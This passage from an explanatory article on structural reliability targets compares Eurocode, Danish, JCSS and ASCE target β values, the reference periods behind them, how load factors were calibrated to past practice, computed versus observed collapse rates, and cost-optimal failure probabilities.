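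ASCE's 2022 tornado rules apply only to buildings in Categories III and IV, so designers need not consider tornadoes for buildings in lower categories. Amoroso, Jampole and Morgan write in *Tornado Effects on Buildings* that news reports attributed the limit to worries about construction costs, but a member of the ASCE committee told them that a study had found tornado loads would govern the design only in those two categories.

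Amoroso and colleagues applied the tornado rules to Mayfield, Kentucky, where a tornado wrecked a candle factory in December 2021. For a flat-roofed Category III building, the tornado rules give a lower roof uplift than the ordinary wind rules, so they don't change the main frame's design. For a Category IV building, the tornado uplift is 24 percent higher than the wind uplift. According to ASCE's maps, a tornado as strong as the one in 2021 strikes a given site in Mayfield about once in 100,000 years. That is rarer than the one failure in about 33,000 years that ASCE accepts for an ordinary member, so a code can meet its targets and still allow such destruction.

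### Why the earthquake targets are looser

ASCE kept the importance factors for earthquakes, which are 1.0 for Categories I and II, 1.25 for III and 1.5 for IV. It also defines the earthquake target differently, as no more than a 1 percent chance of collapse in 50 years for an ordinary building, or about 2 in 10,000 a year.

To get this figure for a site, an engineer multiplies the frequency of each strength of shaking by the chance that it brings the building down, and adds up the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site has moderate shaking once in 500 years, very strong shaking once in 2,500 years and extreme shaking once in 5,000 years. If the building's chances of collapse are 1, 10 and 70 percent, the total is

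0.00002 + 0.00004 + 0.00014 = 0.0002 a year

which is the target. ASCE draws the earthquake maps so that this sum comes out about the same everywhere. The shaking on the map is the "risk-targeted maximum considered earthquake", and the 2010 edition limited the chance of collapse in it to 10 percent for Categories I and II, 6 percent for III and 3 percent for IV.

The importance factors fit these limits fairly well. If the shaking needed to bring a building down is lognormal with a scatter of 0.6, and a building designed for 1.25 times the force can withstand 1.25 times the shaking, a 10 percent chance of collapse falls to about 5 percent. A factor of 1.5 lowers it to 2.5 percent. ideCAD's *Building Performance Targets per ASCE 7-16, FEMA P-695, and NIST*, a software company's help page, cautions that the limits are notional. They express what the code committee intended, and neither experience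 nor in-depth analysis has validated them.

For a Category II building, the accepted yearly probability of collapse in an earthquake is about seven times that of a single member failing gradually under snow or wind. Since a building can lose a member and stay up, collapse should be the rarer event, so this ratio understates the difference in accepted risk.

According to Showalter and Hyde, ASCE explains that earthquake design aims to keep the whole structure from collapsing in a very strong earthquake. That explains why ASCE counts collapses instead of member failures, but not why it accepts more of them. The gap is partly historical. ASCE originally matched its ordinary targets to the reliability of existing buildings, as Amoroso and colleagues note, and those buildings carried their everyday loads with ample margin.

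Cost is probably a better justification, although ASCE's explanation does not mention it. Suppose the yearly frequency of shaking stronger than a given level a is proportional to a⁻ᵏ, with k equal to 2 or 3. Making a building K times as strong then divides its collapse risk by Kᵏ. To reduce that risk from 2 in 10,000 to 3 in 100,000, the building would have to be between 1.9 and 2.6 times as strong. Köhler's bar needed only 11 percent more steel for a similar improvement with a normally distributed load, and roughly 20 percent more with a Gumbel load. Extra safety against earthquakes is much more expensive, and the JCSS recommends lower targets where extra safety is expensive.

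## Over what period is the failure probability counted?

CEN's target β of 3.8 for an ordinary member means about 1 chance of failure in 14,000 over 50 years, or an average of about 1 in 690,000 per year. If the same target applied to each year separately, about 1 member in 280 would fail within 50 years, which corresponds to a 50-year β of only 2.7.

Holický, Marková and Sýkora (2014), in *Target Reliability Levels in Present Standards*, warn that people often confuse the reference period with the design working life, which is how long the owner intends to use the structure without major repairs. EN 1990 suggests design lives of 10 to 100 years, depending on the type of structure. The reference period is only a statistical choice, so an engineer may design a 50-year building with a one-year reference period. The load and the target must then both be for one year. Pairing the heaviest snow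 of a single year with the 50-year target of 3.8 would leave the roof too weak.

### From one year to fifty

The probability that a structure survives one year is Φ(β₁). If survival in each year is independent of survival in the others, the probability of surviving n years is that number multiplied by itself n times:

Φ(βₙ) = Φ(β₁)ⁿ

An annual β of 4.7 means a failure probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Over 50 years the probability is almost exactly 50 times as large, 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, which gives a β of 3.83. Köhler converts in the other direction and gets an annual β of 4.68 from a 50-year β of 3.8. CEN's two values for the middle class, 4.7 and 3.8, are therefore the same target under this formula.

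CEN's pairs for the other classes fit less well. An annual 4.2 converts to 3.2 over 50 years, where CEN gives 3.3 for RC1, and an annual 5.2 converts to 4.4, where CEN gives 4.3 for RC3. CEN spaced the classes 0.5 apart for both periods, but a step of 0.5 over 50 years corresponds to only about 0.4 over one year.

### When one year resembles the next

The formula assumes that each year is independent of the others. That is reasonable for the year's heaviest snowfall but wrong for the strength of a beam, which is fixed when the steel is made. BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002) therefore limits the formula to cases where the main uncertainty comes from loads whose yearly maxima are independent.

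At the other extreme is a structure that carries only its own weight and does not deteriorate. It either falls down at the start or stands indefinitely, so its lifetime probability of failure is all in the first year. The annual and 50-year values of β are then equal, so a 50-year β of 3.8 corresponds to an annual β of 3.8. According to Holický and colleagues, masonry, foundations and underground structures can come close to this.

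For the cases in between, Holický and colleagues use an independence interval of k years. They treat failures within one interval as fully dependent and failures in different intervals as independent, so that with an annual failure probability p,

P over n years = 1 − (1 − p)^(n/k)

They suggest an interval of 5 to 10 years where the long-term part of a floor load governs. The interval makes a large difference to the annual equivalent of 3.8 over 50 years:

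| Independence interval k | Annual β equivalent to 3.8 over 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.7 |
| 5 years | 4.3 |
| 10 years | 4.2 |
| 50 years | 3.8 |

Holický and colleagues also take up a 2002 suggestion that engineers should read the 50-year target of 3.8 as an annual target of 4.5, because full independence between years is unrealistic. These two values correspond to an independence interval of a little over two years.

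According to Köhler, engineers can ignore the correlation between failures in two different years if it is below about 0.5. This correlation is roughly the share of the total uncertainty that comes from things that stay the same, such as strength, self-weight and errors in the calculation model. In *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts*, de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars (2023) analysed a typical member with one variable load, and their figures put this share at 0.57. The annual β equivalent to a 50-year β of 3.8 was 4.62, only slightly below the 4.68 for independent years.

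The same researchers also looked at bridges, where the correlation can be stronger. They modelled a 50-metre span with traffic loads based on vehicles weighed on a Dutch motorway. Self-weight made up 70 percent of the load in a concrete version and 30 percent in a steel version. They set each bridge's strength so that β over 50 years was exactly 3.8, then calculated the probability of failure in each year for a bridge that had survived until then.

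The concrete bridge had its lowest annual β, 4.3, in the first year, when its failure probability was about six times the 50-year average. A bridge with unusually weak concrete will probably fail early if it fails at all, so each year of survival makes hidden weakness less likely. The steel bridge's annual β was more constant, with a low of 4.6, because changing traffic mattered more than the bridge's fixed strength.

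Fatigue reverses the order because cracks grow under repeated traffic, making failure most likely in the last year. For the middle class, de Vries and colleagues found a lowest annual β of 4.3 for fatigue as well.

### Four codes on an annual basis

The table compares the targets for an ordinary structure. The third column assumes independent years, and the last column assumes an independence interval of ten years, which is plausible for a heavy structure. Conversion affects only the Eurocode and American rows, because Denmark and the JCSS already set their targets for one year.

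| Code | 50-year β | Annual β, independent years | Annual chance of failure, independent years | Annual β, ten-year interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurocode, CC2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 1 in 770,000 | 4.2 |
| Denmark, CC2 | – | 4.3 | 1 in 117,000 | 4.3 |
| JCSS, moderate consequences, normal cost | – | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 | 4.2 |
| United States, Category II, gradual failure | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1 in 37,000 | 3.5 |

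The American figure comes from dividing the 50-year probability, 1.35 × 10⁻³, by 50, which agrees with ASCE's own annual value.

For heavy structures, most of the difference between the Eurocode, Denmark and the JCSS comes from the conversion. CEN's 4.7 overstates what its own 3.8 requires of them. For light structures that mainly carry traffic, wind or snow, the Eurocode is stricter. The steel bridge's 4.6 means an annual failure probability about one-sixth of that implied by the JCSS's 4.2. Part of this gap may arise because CEN's target is for each member, while the JCSS target is for the structural system, or for the one member that dominates its failure. The JCSS calls for a higher value where several members are equally critical.

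The conversion also weakens Köhler's finding that Eurocode members fall short of CEN's minimum values, because the comparison used the annual minimum of 4.7. A member that mostly carries its own weight can fall below that and still meet the 50-year minimum of 3.8.

The reference period does not explain the gap between Europe and the United States, since 3.8 and 3.0 are both 50-year values. Part of the gap comes from the type of failure. The American 3.0 is for members that fail gradually, and the 3.5 for members that fail suddenly is equivalent to an annual 4.4. The choice of distribution could account for much of the rest. According to a note in the Eurocode, CEN evaluated β with normal distributions for variable loads "for simplicity", although extreme-value distributions would have been more appropriate. Changing the distributions lowered the β of Köhler's bar by 0.9, slightly more than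 the 0.8 gap between the European and American values.

### Annual or lifetime targets?

The case for annual targets is strongest where lives are at risk. Someone who works in an office for a year faces that year's risk, however long the owner plans to keep the building. Safety regulators also usually express individual risk per year, so an annual target is easier to compare with the risk from other dangers. The Danish annex recommends annual values in these cases.

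De Vries and colleagues argue that a lifetime target limits only the total failure probability, so a bridge can meet it by being very safe in its early years even if corrosion or cracking makes it unacceptably dangerous in its last few. An annual target applies to the worst year. In practice, the engineer checks the first year for ordinary strength and the last year for fatigue.

Lifetime targets fit the owner's decision better. The owner decides once how much steel to buy and then has the building for perhaps 50 years, so it is natural to weigh the price against the chance of losing the building over that whole period. Holický and colleagues recommend targets of 3.3, 3.8 and 4.3 for the three classes over the design life, commonly 50 years for buildings and 100 for bridges. Even de Vries and colleagues accept that a fixed period suits new structures.

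For an ordinary new building, the choice of period hardly affects the design. In de Vries and colleagues' typical member, moving from a 50-year to a one-year calculation changed the factor on variable load from 1.59 to 1.49 and the factor on strength from 1.21 to 1.25. They judged these changes too small to require new partial factors. In *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design*, Meinen and Steenbergen studied a large number of structural elements and recommended that EN 1990 switch to the one-year period, finding that the Eurocodes for individual materials would need no recalibration.

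The choice matters more for existing structures. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch public works authority, has required a β of 2.5 over 15 years for some bridges on secondary roads, 3.3 over 30 years for other bridges built before 2012, and 4.3 over 100 years for new ones. These requirements are hard to compare because their periods differ. For the heavy concrete bridge, de Vries and colleagues converted them to lowest annual β values of 2.8, 3.7 and 4.9. An annual β of 2.8 means a failure probability of about 1 in 390 per year, though the calculation treats an old bridge as new and so ignores the decades it has already survived. They proposed raising this value to 3.4, or about 1 in 3,000, because 2.8 fell below the Dutch minimum for human safety.

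De Vries and colleagues propose annual values of 3.8, 4.3 and 4.7 for the Eurocode classes, the same three that Denmark uses. A single annual value per class cannot match current practice for both heavy and light structures. At 4.3, a designer could make the light steel bridge weaker than the present rules allow, which would make its failure in the first year about four times as likely. They call this a small break with current rules.

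CEN has not settled which period to use. According to *Reliability levels related to different reference periods and consequence classes* (Holicky, Diamantidis and Sykora, 2018), a 2017 draft of the new EN 1990 gave annual targets but did not link them to the design life, and Formichi's central reference value is still a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years.

### Short lives and temporary works

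EN 1990:2002 does not specify the target for a design life other than 50 years. Köhler identifies two options, which are to keep the annual target or to keep the lifetime probability. With independent years, they give:

| Design life | Annual β if the lifetime β stays at 3.8 | Lifetime β if the annual β stays at 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 5 years | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 10 years | 4.3 | 4.2 |
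| 50 years | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 100 years | 4.8 | 3.7 |

If the lifetime β stays at 3.8, a hall that stands for one year may be 50 times as likely to fail in that year as a permanent hall. If a fairground puts up a new hall every year for 50 years, each with a β of 3.8, the chance that at least one fails is about 1 in 280, compared with 1 in 14,000 for a permanent hall on the same site. Visitors would have no reason to accept this difference. Keeping the annual target removes the difference, but the owner then pays for nearly the strength of a permanent hall and uses it for only one year.

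The JCSS partly agrees with the owner. For structures with a service life of less than about ten years, it allows designers to lower β by half a class or a full class. On its cost scale, a full class lowers the normal value from 4.2 to 3.3, which makes failure in any one year about 36 times as likely. The economic argument is that a short-lived structure has less time to recover the price of extra steel, which is more persuasive for a temporary warehouse than for a temporary grandstand. The size of the reduction is also open to question. *The Target Reliability And Design Working Life* reports that the economically best β depends mainly on the cost of failure relative to the cost of strengthening, and less on the design life. Steenbergen, Rózsás and Vrouwenvelder, in *Target reliability of new and existing structures*, also start from cost and propose annual targets that do not depend on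 the design life.

Holický and colleagues advise designers of temporary structures to consult an expert about the target reliability. The Dutch standard for existing structures, NEN 8700, has a firmer rule for old buildings and bridges near the end of their use. In all but the lowest consequence class, engineers must assess a structure as if it had to last 15 more years, even if they expect it to stay in service for only five.

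## Where did the target numbers come from, and do they describe real failures?

Researchers proposed most of the targets compared so far within about fifteen years. In Vrouwenvelder's timeline, no code has a formal target before 1970. The first entry is Ligtenberg's 1971 work for the JCSS and TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The European Concrete Committee (CEB) then proposed targets in 1976, the Nordic committee NKB in 1978 and the German standards institute DIN in 1981. Targets reached codes of practice only after about 1985.

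Earlier engineers designed with safety factors rather than probabilities. In NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, Bruce Ellingwood, who led the American work, explains that a designer might keep the stress in a steel beam below 60 percent of the stress at which the steel yields. This gave a safety factor of 5/3, a value judgement based on experience, and nobody knew what risk of failure it implied. Ellingwood thinks this worked well as long as building methods changed slowly. Then a series of disasters, including the 1971 San Fernando earthquake and the 1978 collapse of the Hartford Civic Arena roof under snow and ice, exposed weaknesses in the codes. By then researchers had also learned to do calculations that treated loads and strengths as random.

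The early target values that Vrouwenvelder collected, from around 1985, range from 3.0 to 4.7, partly because some are for one year and others for 50. In 1981, a German study by König and Hosser gave 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for 50 years, the same two numbers that CEN published for its middle class two decades later. CEN may have taken them from that study, but Köhler could find no documentation of how anyone derived or justified the 4.7.

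### How calibration works

Code committees mostly set their targets by calibrating to designs that engineers already trusted. They picked representative members, sized each one by the old code, and computed its β. They took an average of these values as the target, then looked for new factors that would bring all the designs as close to it as possible.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the old code has a single rule, that a member's average strength must be 1.8 times its average total load. One member is a heavy floor whose load is 80 percent permanent. The other is a light roof whose load is 20 percent permanent and 80 percent snow. Strength and both types of load are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 percent of the mean for permanent load, 25 percent for variable load and 10 percent for strength.

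| | Heavy floor | Light roof |
|---|---|---|
| β under the old rule | 4.19 | 2.97 |
| Strength needed for the average β of 3.58, as a multiple of total load | 1.63 | 2.02 |

The old rule made the floor safer than the roof because permanent load is easier to predict. If the committee replaces the single factor with two, 1.49 on permanent load and 2.15 on variable load, both members have a β of exactly 3.58. The floor loses about 10 percent of its strength and the roof gains about 12 percent. The average β does not change, but the average chance of failure falls from about 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 5,800, because nearly all the risk was in the roof.

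A real committee has hundreds of designs and only a few factors, so it cannot hit the target everywhere. It chooses the set of factors γ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

M(γ) = Σ wₖ (βₖ(γ) − β_target)²

Here βₖ is the reliability index of design k, and the weight wₖ reflects how common that kind of design is. Squaring the difference from the target makes large deviations count much more than small ones. It also penalises a design above the target as heavily as one equally far below it.

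### The American calibration

Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell carried out the American calibration in the summer of 1979. NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, published it in June 1980. The four engineers took members designed to the codes of the day, in steel, concrete, masonry, aluminium and timber, and computed β over 50 years. The results varied enormously:

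| Design under the 1979 codes | β |
|---|---|
| Some metal members in tension | 1.5 |
| Steel beam, mainly earthquake load, Los Angeles | 1.5 |
| Steel beam, mainly earthquake load, Boston | 2.0 |
| Glued-laminated timber beams | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| Many beams and columns in common use | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Brick wall, uninspected workmanship | 4.7 |
| Brick wall, inspected workmanship | 7.4 |

From these they chose targets of 3.0 for permanent load combined with snow or with people and furniture, 2.5 for combinations with wind, and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes. ASCE still uses 3.0 for an ordinary member that fails gradually. They wanted the new criterion to produce designs "essentially the same, in an overall sense" as existing ones, because they thought codes should change cautiously.

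They summed the squares of the gaps in required strength instead of the gaps in β, but the principle was the same. The weights were a matter of judgement. For reinforced concrete, they gave the most weight to members whose live load (people and furniture) is half the permanent load, and for steel, to those whose live load is twice the permanent load. They admitted that these choices were not supported by extensive data, though the results depended more on the range of load mixes than on the weights within it.

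The four engineers again relied on judgement when they set the final load factors. The calculation gave a factor of about 1.10 on permanent load, but they doubted that the profession would accept so low a number and chose 1.2. For steel beams, it gave factors of 2.10 on live load and 2.32 on snow, but they wanted one factor for both loads and all materials, and settled on 1.6. The committees for steel, concrete and other materials could make up part of the difference by adjusting their own resistance factors.

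The low targets for wind and earthquakes also came from existing practice. The four engineers left the profession to debate whether to defend these targets, raise them, or conclude that the margins for ordinary loads were too generous. The American load standard adopted their factors in 1982, and according to Ellingwood the factors stayed essentially unchanged for the rest of the century. Code writers in Canada, Australia, Japan and Europe adopted similar load combinations.

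### Do Eurocode designs reach 3.8?

For two decades it was unclear how well CEN's factors matched its target. In the fullest test, *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023) sized 810 representative designs with the Eurocode factors and computed β for each over 50 years. The designs covered nine combinations of material and failure mode, from steel beams in bending to pile foundations. They carried varying proportions of self-weight, other permanent load, wind, snow and imposed load (the European term for people and furniture). Common designs were weighted more heavily, with concrete beams in bending given 40 percent of the weight and glued-laminated timber 3.5 percent.

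CEN lets each country choose among three rules for combining loads. In the table, G is the permanent load and Q is the variable load. The factor ψ is 0.5 for snow, 0.6 for wind and 0.7 for imposed load.

| Load the member must resist | Weighted mean β | Standard deviation of β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35G + 1.5Q | 3.74 | 0.46 |
| The larger of 1.35G + 1.5ψQ and 1.15G + 1.5Q | 3.51 | 0.39 |
| The larger of 1.35G and 1.15G + 1.5Q | 3.48 | 0.37 |

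The simplest rule gives an average β closest to 3.8 but also the widest spread, from about 2.4 to 4.5. Its least reliable design therefore has a computed probability of failure about 2,400 times that of its most reliable. The other two rules give more even results but lower averages. Without the weights, all three averages are about 0.1 lower.

The size of the averages' shortfall from 3.8 depends on the assumed distributions, and Köhler and colleagues advise reading it with moderation. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* applied its own probability models to a large set of designs and found averages generally above the target. It also found a large scatter, with a non-negligible share of designs falling short. The finding that reliability is uneven is therefore firmer than the findings about its average level.

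The spread in β matters for safety because the least reliable designs contribute most of the risk. If β followed a bell curve with a mean of 3.74 and a standard deviation of 0.46, the average chance of failure would be about 1 in 2,900, compared with about 1 in 11,000 if every design had a β of 3.74.

Köhler and colleagues then recalibrated the load factors under the simplest rule, keeping the material factors fixed but allowing a separate factor for each type of variable load. The factor on permanent load fell from 1.35 to 1.19. The present code's single factor of 1.5 on variable loads became 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for imposed load. The standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24, and most of the remaining spread was between materials. On the same bell-curve assumption, the average chance of failure would drop to about 1 in 7,200 with no change in mean β.

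Snow needs so large a factor partly because its code value is lower, relative to the average 50-year maximum, than that of imposed load. The study assumes that the code value of imposed load is 35 percent above its average 50-year maximum, while the code value of snow load is about 18 percent below its own. The study also assumes that real snow loads average 19 percent less than the load model predicts, which roughly cancels that shortfall but leaves snow without the margin that imposed load has.

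National choices widen the spread further. The JRC study by Markova, Sousa and colleagues, *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, covered members designed with the values that 20 European countries had set for themselves. Its results ran from 2.9 for a Latvian floor slab to 6.8 for a British masonry wall. For the most common floor loads, reliability matched CEN's recommendation. Markova and colleagues singled out shortfalls mostly in buildings for crowds. They recommended special attention to steel members in concert and sports halls, and to composite and timber members in those halls and in theatres and churches. Concert halls are CC3 buildings, so some of the weaker margins are in the class with the most serious consequences of failure.

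### Why CEN did not change the factors

The writers of the second generation of Eurocodes knew what recalibration would do. Formichi quotes the explanation in the JRC's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), which describes the result as a drastic increase in the factors on variable loads with some decrease on permanent loads. The report gives three reasons for caution about such a jump in dimensions:

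- The theoretical basis is open to question.
- The track record of existing structures shows no urgent need for a change.
- The economic consequences could be far-reaching.

The report calls the existing factors of 1.35 and 1.50 a good and acceptable compromise.

The third reason is easy to check with the recalibrated factors. A light roof that carries 1 unit of permanent load and 3 of snow has a design load of 1.35 + 4.5 = 5.85 under the present factors and 1.19 + 7.05 = 8.24 under the new ones, an increase of 41 percent. For a heavy floor with 3 units of permanent load and 1 of imposed load, the design load falls by 7 percent, from 5.55 to 5.17. Makers of light steel and timber roofs would bear most of the cost, while concrete floors would become cheaper. A milder option in the JRC report, with factors of 1.20 on permanent load and 1.75 on all variable loads, raises the roof's design load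 by about 10 percent.

The first reason also has some merit, because a 41 percent increase is a lot to base on assumed distributions, and Köhler and colleagues call their own calibration preliminary. They still think that separate load factors would complicate designers' work only moderately, and that the present unevenness wastes material and so holds back sustainable building. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) reports that discussion of target levels and load factors for the second generation is continuing.

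### What "notional" means

Taken literally, the β of 7.4 for an inspected brick wall in 1979 means that about one such wall in 15 trillion would fail in 50 years. The real failure rate must be higher, if only because lorries sometimes hit walls. The American engineers called such a figure a "notional" probability, which is useful at best for comparing designs and does not measure how often walls fail.

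One reason, as Köhler's bar showed, is that β depends on the distributions the engineer assumes. In his 2020 note, Köhler therefore describes reliability as an attribute of the analysis and says engineers are mistaken to treat it as a property of the structure.

A second reason is hidden safety, the reserves that engineers leave out of their calculations. A cautious formula may underestimate a member's strength, or the cladding may carry some of the wind load that the calculation puts entirely on the frame. Engineers can measure some of these reserves. Köhler and colleagues assume that steel beams in bending are on average 15 percent stronger than the design formula predicts, and aluminium beams 27 percent stronger. By the formula Δβ = ln K / V, overlooking a 15 percent reserve (K = 1.15) lowers the computed β by about 0.56 if the combined scatter V is 0.25, which is more than the gap between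 adjacent consequence classes.

Such a reserve went unmeasured for decades in the American wind target. In 1980 the four engineers accepted a β of 2.5 for wind, though they suspected that buildings were safer than calculated. Nearly forty years later, McAllister and colleagues found that better data on wind direction removed much of the gap in calculated reliability between wind and gravity loads.

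The third reason, which works in the opposite direction, is that the models leave out gross errors, such as a missing reinforcing bar or a wrong drawing. CEN's new edition makes no allowance for these errors and tells designers to guard against them by other means, such as checking. JCSS says that its targets are for structures as designed, not as built, and that they exclude failures from human error, ignorance and non-structural causes.

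Calibration to past practice avoids part of this problem. If a committee uses the same model for the old code and the new one, the model's errors largely cancel. For example, if the model underestimates the strength of every steel beam by 15 percent, the target comes out correspondingly low and the new beams still end up the right size. Köhler notes that this works only if the bias affects all the factors being calibrated in the same way. The method fails when a committee takes a target from one model and applies it with another, or carries it over from steel to masonry.

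Because the errors cancel, a code can work well even if its target β is wrong as a forecast of failures, so a good safety record does not show that 3.8 is the true reliability of any structure.

### Computed and observed collapse rates

Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, compared the median published failure probability with the median observed collapse frequency for each type of structure. The table gives both for a one-year period.

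| Structure | Computed failure | Observed collapse | Computed ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings (without earthquake collapses) | 1 in 94,000 | 1 in 303,000 | 3.2 |
| Bridges | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 8,500 | 1.7 |
| Tunnels | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 4,700 | 2.5 |
| Retaining walls | 1 in 740 | 1 in 1,230 | 1.7 |
| Dams | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 3,300 | 1.1 |
| Wind turbines | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 10,600 | 1.3 |
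| Nuclear power plants | 1 in 49,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 0.9 |

Proske puts the typical ratio at about 2, which means structures are on average somewhat safer than calculations suggest. He attributes the margin to "implicit safety", which includes quality control and conservative assumptions. For stadiums he prints a ratio of 2.5, but the two probabilities listed beside it give 8.5. He describes several of his arguments as theses that still need proof, and notes that data quality varies by type of structure.

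The observed rate for buildings falls within the range of the code targets. It is about 2.5 times the annual target for the Eurocode's middle class, 1 in 770,000, but only a quarter of the JCSS's 1 in 75,000 and an eighth of the American 1 in 37,000. None of these comparisons is like for like, because the Eurocode and American targets are for single members, not whole buildings, and most existing buildings predate the present codes.

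The two columns also cover different events. Rivers cause most bridge collapses, by washing out foundations or piling debris against the piers, and the German flood of July 2021 alone destroyed at least 62 bridges. The β calculated for a girder under traffic does not include the risk of a river undermining a pier. The observed rate also includes failures from gross errors, which the computed rate normally leaves out. A ratio near 2 could therefore come from two large errors that offset each other, because the models may underestimate the strength of real structures while omitting some causes of failure. The comparison shows that structures do not fail hundreds of times more often than engineers compute, but it cannot confirm any particular target.

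Bridges also collapsed far less often in the early twenty-first century than in the nineteenth, but the targets contributed little to the decline. Lack of knowledge caused more than half of the collapses before 1900 and now causes almost none. Proske thinks the target level in older standards probably differed only slightly from today's. He attributes the decline to more thorough checks, higher design loads for floods and earthquakes, and better maintenance. For example, road bridges in Italy collapse under traffic more often than those in other European countries, which he attributes to poor maintenance because differences in the standards do not explain it.

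### Was past practice right?

Calibration assumes that the old designs were about right. Köhler's version is that existing practice is optimal on average, which he calls a strong but reasonable assumption. His reasons are that codes have not made building so expensive that necessary structures go unbuilt, and that society seems to accept the risk from the buildings it has.

The second argument is stronger. If ordinary buildings were dangerously weak, people would have noticed, and Ellingwood describes a profession that has learned largely from public failures. Köhler and colleagues add that countries have used all three Eurocode combination rules for about 20 years without any reported rise in failures. But a lack of reports is weaker evidence than a count of failures. Suppose a country had put up a million buildings over those 20 years, each with one critical member, for a total of about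 10 million building-years. If the computed probabilities were literally true, we would expect about 18 failures at a β of 3.74 and 50 at 3.48. A careful register of failures could show that difference, but Köhler and colleagues do not cite one.

The cost argument cannot rule out that codes are too safe. A perfectly balanced code and a code that wasted a tenth of all structural steel would both produce very few collapses. The waste wouldn't stop anyone from building either, because the structure is only part of the price. In the Baltimore snow example, a heavier structure barely changed the total cost. A collapse also brings an inquiry and often a stricter rule, but nobody investigates a beam that is 20 percent too strong.

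Ellingwood notes, however, that safety factors generally fell over the past century, so the profession does not simply add margin after each disaster. Knowledge of loads and materials improved over the same period, so a smaller factor did not necessarily make a beam less safe. The falling collapse rates suggest that, overall, engineers used much of the new knowledge to make structures safer.

The spread in reliability also casts doubt on the assumption. A practice that produced a β of 1.5 for some tension members and 7.4 for some brick walls could be right on average but wrong for both. Some variation is sensible, since extra safety is cheaper in some members than in others, and a wall may need its thickness to keep out rain or noise. But the differences Köhler and colleagues found come largely from applying one factor to wind, snow and crowd loads alike, which has no such justification.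 Calibration can remove much of that unevenness, but it cannot show whether the average should change, because it takes that average as its starting point.

To find that out, someone has to work out the best level without relying on past practice. JCSS offers a partial check, because it derived its targets from a cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures and reports that they are compatible with calibration studies and statistical observations. The check's independence depends on how the cost of a failure is estimated. Köhler suggests inferring that cost from existing codes, assuming they are optimal on average. Using that cost to calculate the best reliability will reproduce existing practice.

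## What failure probability minimises total cost?

A committee can also derive a target from costs rather than from past practice. As with the barn and the stadium, it looks for the point beyond which adding material costs more than it saves in expected failure losses. The failure probability at that point is the economic optimum.

### The simplest version

Vrouwenvelder writes the total cost of a structure as

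C = C₀ + C₁X + nC_f·P, with P = exp(−X/a)

X is a dimension that the designer chooses, such as the cross-sectional area of a bar, and C₁ is the price of one more unit of it. C₀ is the rest of the construction cost, C_f is the cost of a failure, n is the number of years in use, and P is the annual probability of failure. The constant a determines how quickly P falls as X increases, and adding 2.3a to X divides P by ten.

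The total is lowest where one more unit of X costs exactly as much as it saves. The unit costs C₁ and lowers the expected loss by nC_f·P/a, so

P = aC₁ / (nC_f)

For Köhler's bar, a is about 0.14, because half a square millimetre of extra steel made failure about 37 times less likely. Suppose, with invented costs, that each extra square millimetre adds 5 percent to the construction cost, that the structure stands for 50 years, and that a failure costs three times as much as construction. Then

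P = (0.14 × 0.05) / (50 × 3) ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1 in 21,000 a year, which is a β of 3.9.

If a failure cost thirty times as much as construction, the best failure probability would be ten times smaller. The bar would need only 0.32 square millimetres more steel, which adds 1.6 percent to the construction cost. A hundredfold increase in failure cost would add 3.2 percent, because the extra steel grows only with the logarithm of that increase. The remaining expected loss, nC_f·P, equals aC₁ whatever a failure costs, which here is 0.7 percent of the construction cost.

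Making a structure too weak costs more than making it too strong by the same factor in failure probability. If the actual probability is k times the optimum, the total cost rises by aC₁(k − 1 − ln k). In the example, a bar with ten times the optimal failure probability adds 4.7 percent of the construction cost, while one with a tenth of it adds 1 percent. A committee that is unsure of its figures should therefore set the target failure probability below its estimate of the optimum.

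### Rebuilding, interest and replacement

The simple version treats a loss in forty years as if it happened today, and it ignores what follows a collapse. Rackwitz (2002), in *Risk acceptability and optimization*, assumes that society rebuilds after each failure and discounts future costs to their present value. Köhler gives a version that also allows for structures that people replace because they no longer need them:

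C = (C₀ + C₁X) + (C₀ + C₁X + H)·P/r + (C₀ + C₁X + D)·ω/r

The total cost is made up of the costs of building, failures and replacement. After a failure, society pays to rebuild the same structure and bears the further harm H. The obsolescence rate ω is the chance that a structure becomes obsolete in a given year, about 0.02 for a 50-year life, and D is the cost of demolition. Dividing a yearly cost that continues forever by the interest rate r gives its value today. At 3 percent, one euro a year is worth about 33 euros now.

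P is normally tiny beside r and ω, and C₁X is small beside C₀, so the condition for the lowest cost is approximately

−dP/dX = C₁(r + ω) / (C₀ + H)

The left side is the slope of the probability curve, which is how much one more unit of X lowers P. With the exponential curve the slope is P/a, so

P = aC₁(r + ω) / (C₀ + H)

This is the simple result with r + ω in place of 1/n. If interest is 3 percent and the structure lasts 50 years, r + ω is 0.05 instead of 0.02. The optimal failure probability in the example rises by a factor of 2.5, to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and β falls from 3.9 to 3.7, because distant losses now count for less and society has to buy the extra steel again with each replacement. The cost of demolition drops out of the result because it doesn't depend on how strong the structure was.

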